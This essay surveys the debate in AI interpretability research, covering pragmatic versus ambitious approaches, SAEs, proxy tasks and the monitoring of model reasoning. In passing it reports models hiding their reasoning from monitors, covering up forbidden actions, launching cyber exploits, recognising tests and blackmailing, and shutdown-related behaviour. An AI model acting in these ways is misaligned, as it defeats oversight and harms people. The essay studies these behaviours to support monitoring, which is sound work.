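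One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, the easiest way to monitor it, may be becoming less reliable. Written reasoning shows developers what a model is planning only if the model writes its plans down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers will need tools that inspect activations directly.

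In 2025, reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning was enough to explain its shutdown behaviour, but the same approach could fail on a model that doesn't write down why it acted. DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first would still make sense, but researchers would have to move on to harder methods more often.

The other pressing reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have misbehaved outside planned experiments. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's team has put significant effort into investigating such incidents, including one during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which part of its situation led to the decision.

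Monitoring and investigation need different tools. A probe may be enough for monitoring, which checks for misbehaviour that someone has already described. Investigators know that something went wrong but may not know why, so SAEs, natural language autoencoders and readable neurons may help by suggesting hypotheses.

These reasons are about what newer models do and how urgently developers need to understand it, whereas DeepMind's reasons in March 2025 were largely about how badly SAEs had done on practical tasks. Anthropic's change was not another judgment against SAEs. The team was still developing them in June 2026, when *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and described SAEs as a valuable tool.

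Alongside monitoring and incident investigations, Anthropic's team continues some of its longer-term research, the basic science of how models think and how their training generalises. The work on generalisation has a practical purpose, since Lindsey wants interpretability to help predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

### Can a proxy task quietly stop working?

Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers who optimise hard for a proxy task may solve only the proxy. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now" could do extremely well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own tests, try them on different kinds of data and replace any task that no longer tracks the goal.

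One reviewer of the approach objected in 2026 that this leaves out the hardest part, noticing when the proxy doesn't match the goal. The goal usually concerns future models, so nobody can measure it directly and compare it with the proxy.

The Sonnet 4.5 example supports this objection. Anthropic's alignment tests were a proxy, and they had stopped measuring what Anthropic cared about. A drop to exactly 0% was suspicious enough to investigate, but a fall from 10% to 6% for the same reason might easily have been mistaken for progress. The steering work carried a similar risk, because a team that judged vectors by whether the model stopped mentioning tests would have accepted many that had no effect on its rate of blackmail.

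Using several measures that could fail in different ways gives some protection, though they could all miss the same thing. Lindsey's team seems to have noticed the second problem by looking at both what the model said and what it did. Dropping proxy tasks would not help, because reconstruction error is also a proxy, and its relation to safety is even less clear.

### Do baselines work against understanding?

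*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay, instead criticizes pragmatic researchers for judging interpretability and black-box methods by the same task scores, even though interpretability takes extra work, such as training additional models and working with activations. According to the essay, projects then survive if they beat the baseline, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model. It gives natural language autoencoders as an example of work that fails by both standards. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation, and the model that writes the explanation can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

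A method that explains a model a little better but detects harmful prompts a little worse would look like a failure on most of the benchmarks of 2025, so the general worry is reasonable. But Nanda and colleagues don't ask every project to beat other methods on a benchmark. They think comparison with baselines is crucial when someone proposes a new method. When the contribution is an explanation, they mainly want a prediction that could turn out wrong. For example, if a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply, and it does. A task can also test understanding directly, as Marks and colleagues' auditing game did.

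That game also shows why baselines are worth keeping, since Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of the training data. Natural language autoencoders helped an auditor find a hidden objective without the training data, so it is too strong to say that they fail as practical tools. But the essay is right that a single explanation from them can't be trusted.

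### Discoveries with no obvious use

A commenter on the pragmatic vision objected to its focus on impact, arguing that the most important scientific advances come from open-ended curiosity and that their uses are nearly impossible to predict. Newton and Darwin could not have explained how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed their theories. Asking them for results within ten years might have led them to work on smaller problems.

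Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce a larger share of the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, though members of the team disagree about how much of the field. They expect that too many people already choose basic science because researchers tend to enjoy it, so they argue that the next researcher to choose a project would probably do more good on a practical problem.

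They also see the two-week limit mainly as a point to stop and decide whether to continue. A researcher with promising ideas can carry on, and inherently slow work, such as designing new model architectures, needs longer. This answers part of the objection, but their formal advice allows only one extension without a proxy task, which would still rule out a project that needed a year to produce anything testable. Lindsey's work on the Assistant character took a month or two, and they concede that it might have failed if his group had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

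How much this matters depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and how many researchers take the advice. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a discovery that takes twenty years to become useful will come too late to make it safer. If only some teams become pragmatic, others can still pursue research that may take longer to become useful.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI and first author of the paper that introduced TopK SAEs, defended the older aim four days after the pragmatic vision was published. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should still try to understand fully how neural networks work, and that the field is far from dead. This is Gao's personal opinion, and the rest of OpenAI's interpretability team may not share it.

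One of Gao's main reasons is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. Sonnet 4.5 illustrates this, though the example is not Gao's. A model that behaves well because it has good aims may give the same answers as one that behaves well because it has spotted a test. Steering changed the behaviour but left two explanations open. Following the whole computation from the prompt to the decision to blackmail would show which was right.

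Gao points to progress in finding circuits, the small sets of connected components that carry out a particular computation. The circuits have become simpler, and researchers have better evidence that they do what people think they do. OpenAI contributed to this with its work on circuit sparsity, in which it trained transformers with nearly all their weights set to zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, which makes the circuits easier to trace. Researchers use SAEs, by contrast, to try to untangle a network that has already been trained. In one case, the OpenAI researchers could follow how a small model closed a quoted string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it.

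Nanda and colleagues had already acknowledged some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but saw no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for frontier models. That is a serious obstacle if the aim is to understand the models people use, but less so if small sparse models reveal mechanisms that researchers can look for in ordinary ones.

A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether full understanding is a coherent goal. A large model contains more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter wondered how ambitious interpretability would differ from the pragmatic kind if it aimed for explanations that are good but not certain. They still liked most of the ambitious research, thought much of it more likely to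 carry over to very different future models, and suspected that the two sides might not disagree much about what people should do.

Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and say they would welcome a complex method that demonstrably worked. They want it to be shown to work on tasks, like every other method. The remaining disagreement is about how long to support research that hasn't yet met that standard.

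### Who is still reverse-engineering models

DeepMind and Anthropic are influential but are only part of the field. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on that approach. The entry lists the pragmatic vision among critiques of the approach, so the estimate isn't left over from before the change. DeepMind itself hasn't abandoned SAEs. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after the pragmatic vision, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the public collection of SAEs that the team had used in the harmful-intent test.

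Goodfire is now one of the most optimistic advocates of the ambitious approach. Cammarata wants researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments to test explanations on a large scale. The essay reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, have published an atlas of neurons and traced some of the circuits that let one neuron play different roles in different contexts. This work is close to the original programme of reverse-engineering, with neurons in place of SAE latents. If it works, the reasons for abandoning that programme will look weaker, since several of them came from the difficulty of decomposing activations with a separate dictionary.

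Goodfire's *intentional design* also sets out a plan to use interpretability to steer what models learn during training. This practical aim would fit within DeepMind's approach, even though Goodfire is pursuing a much more complete understanding to reach it.

In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.
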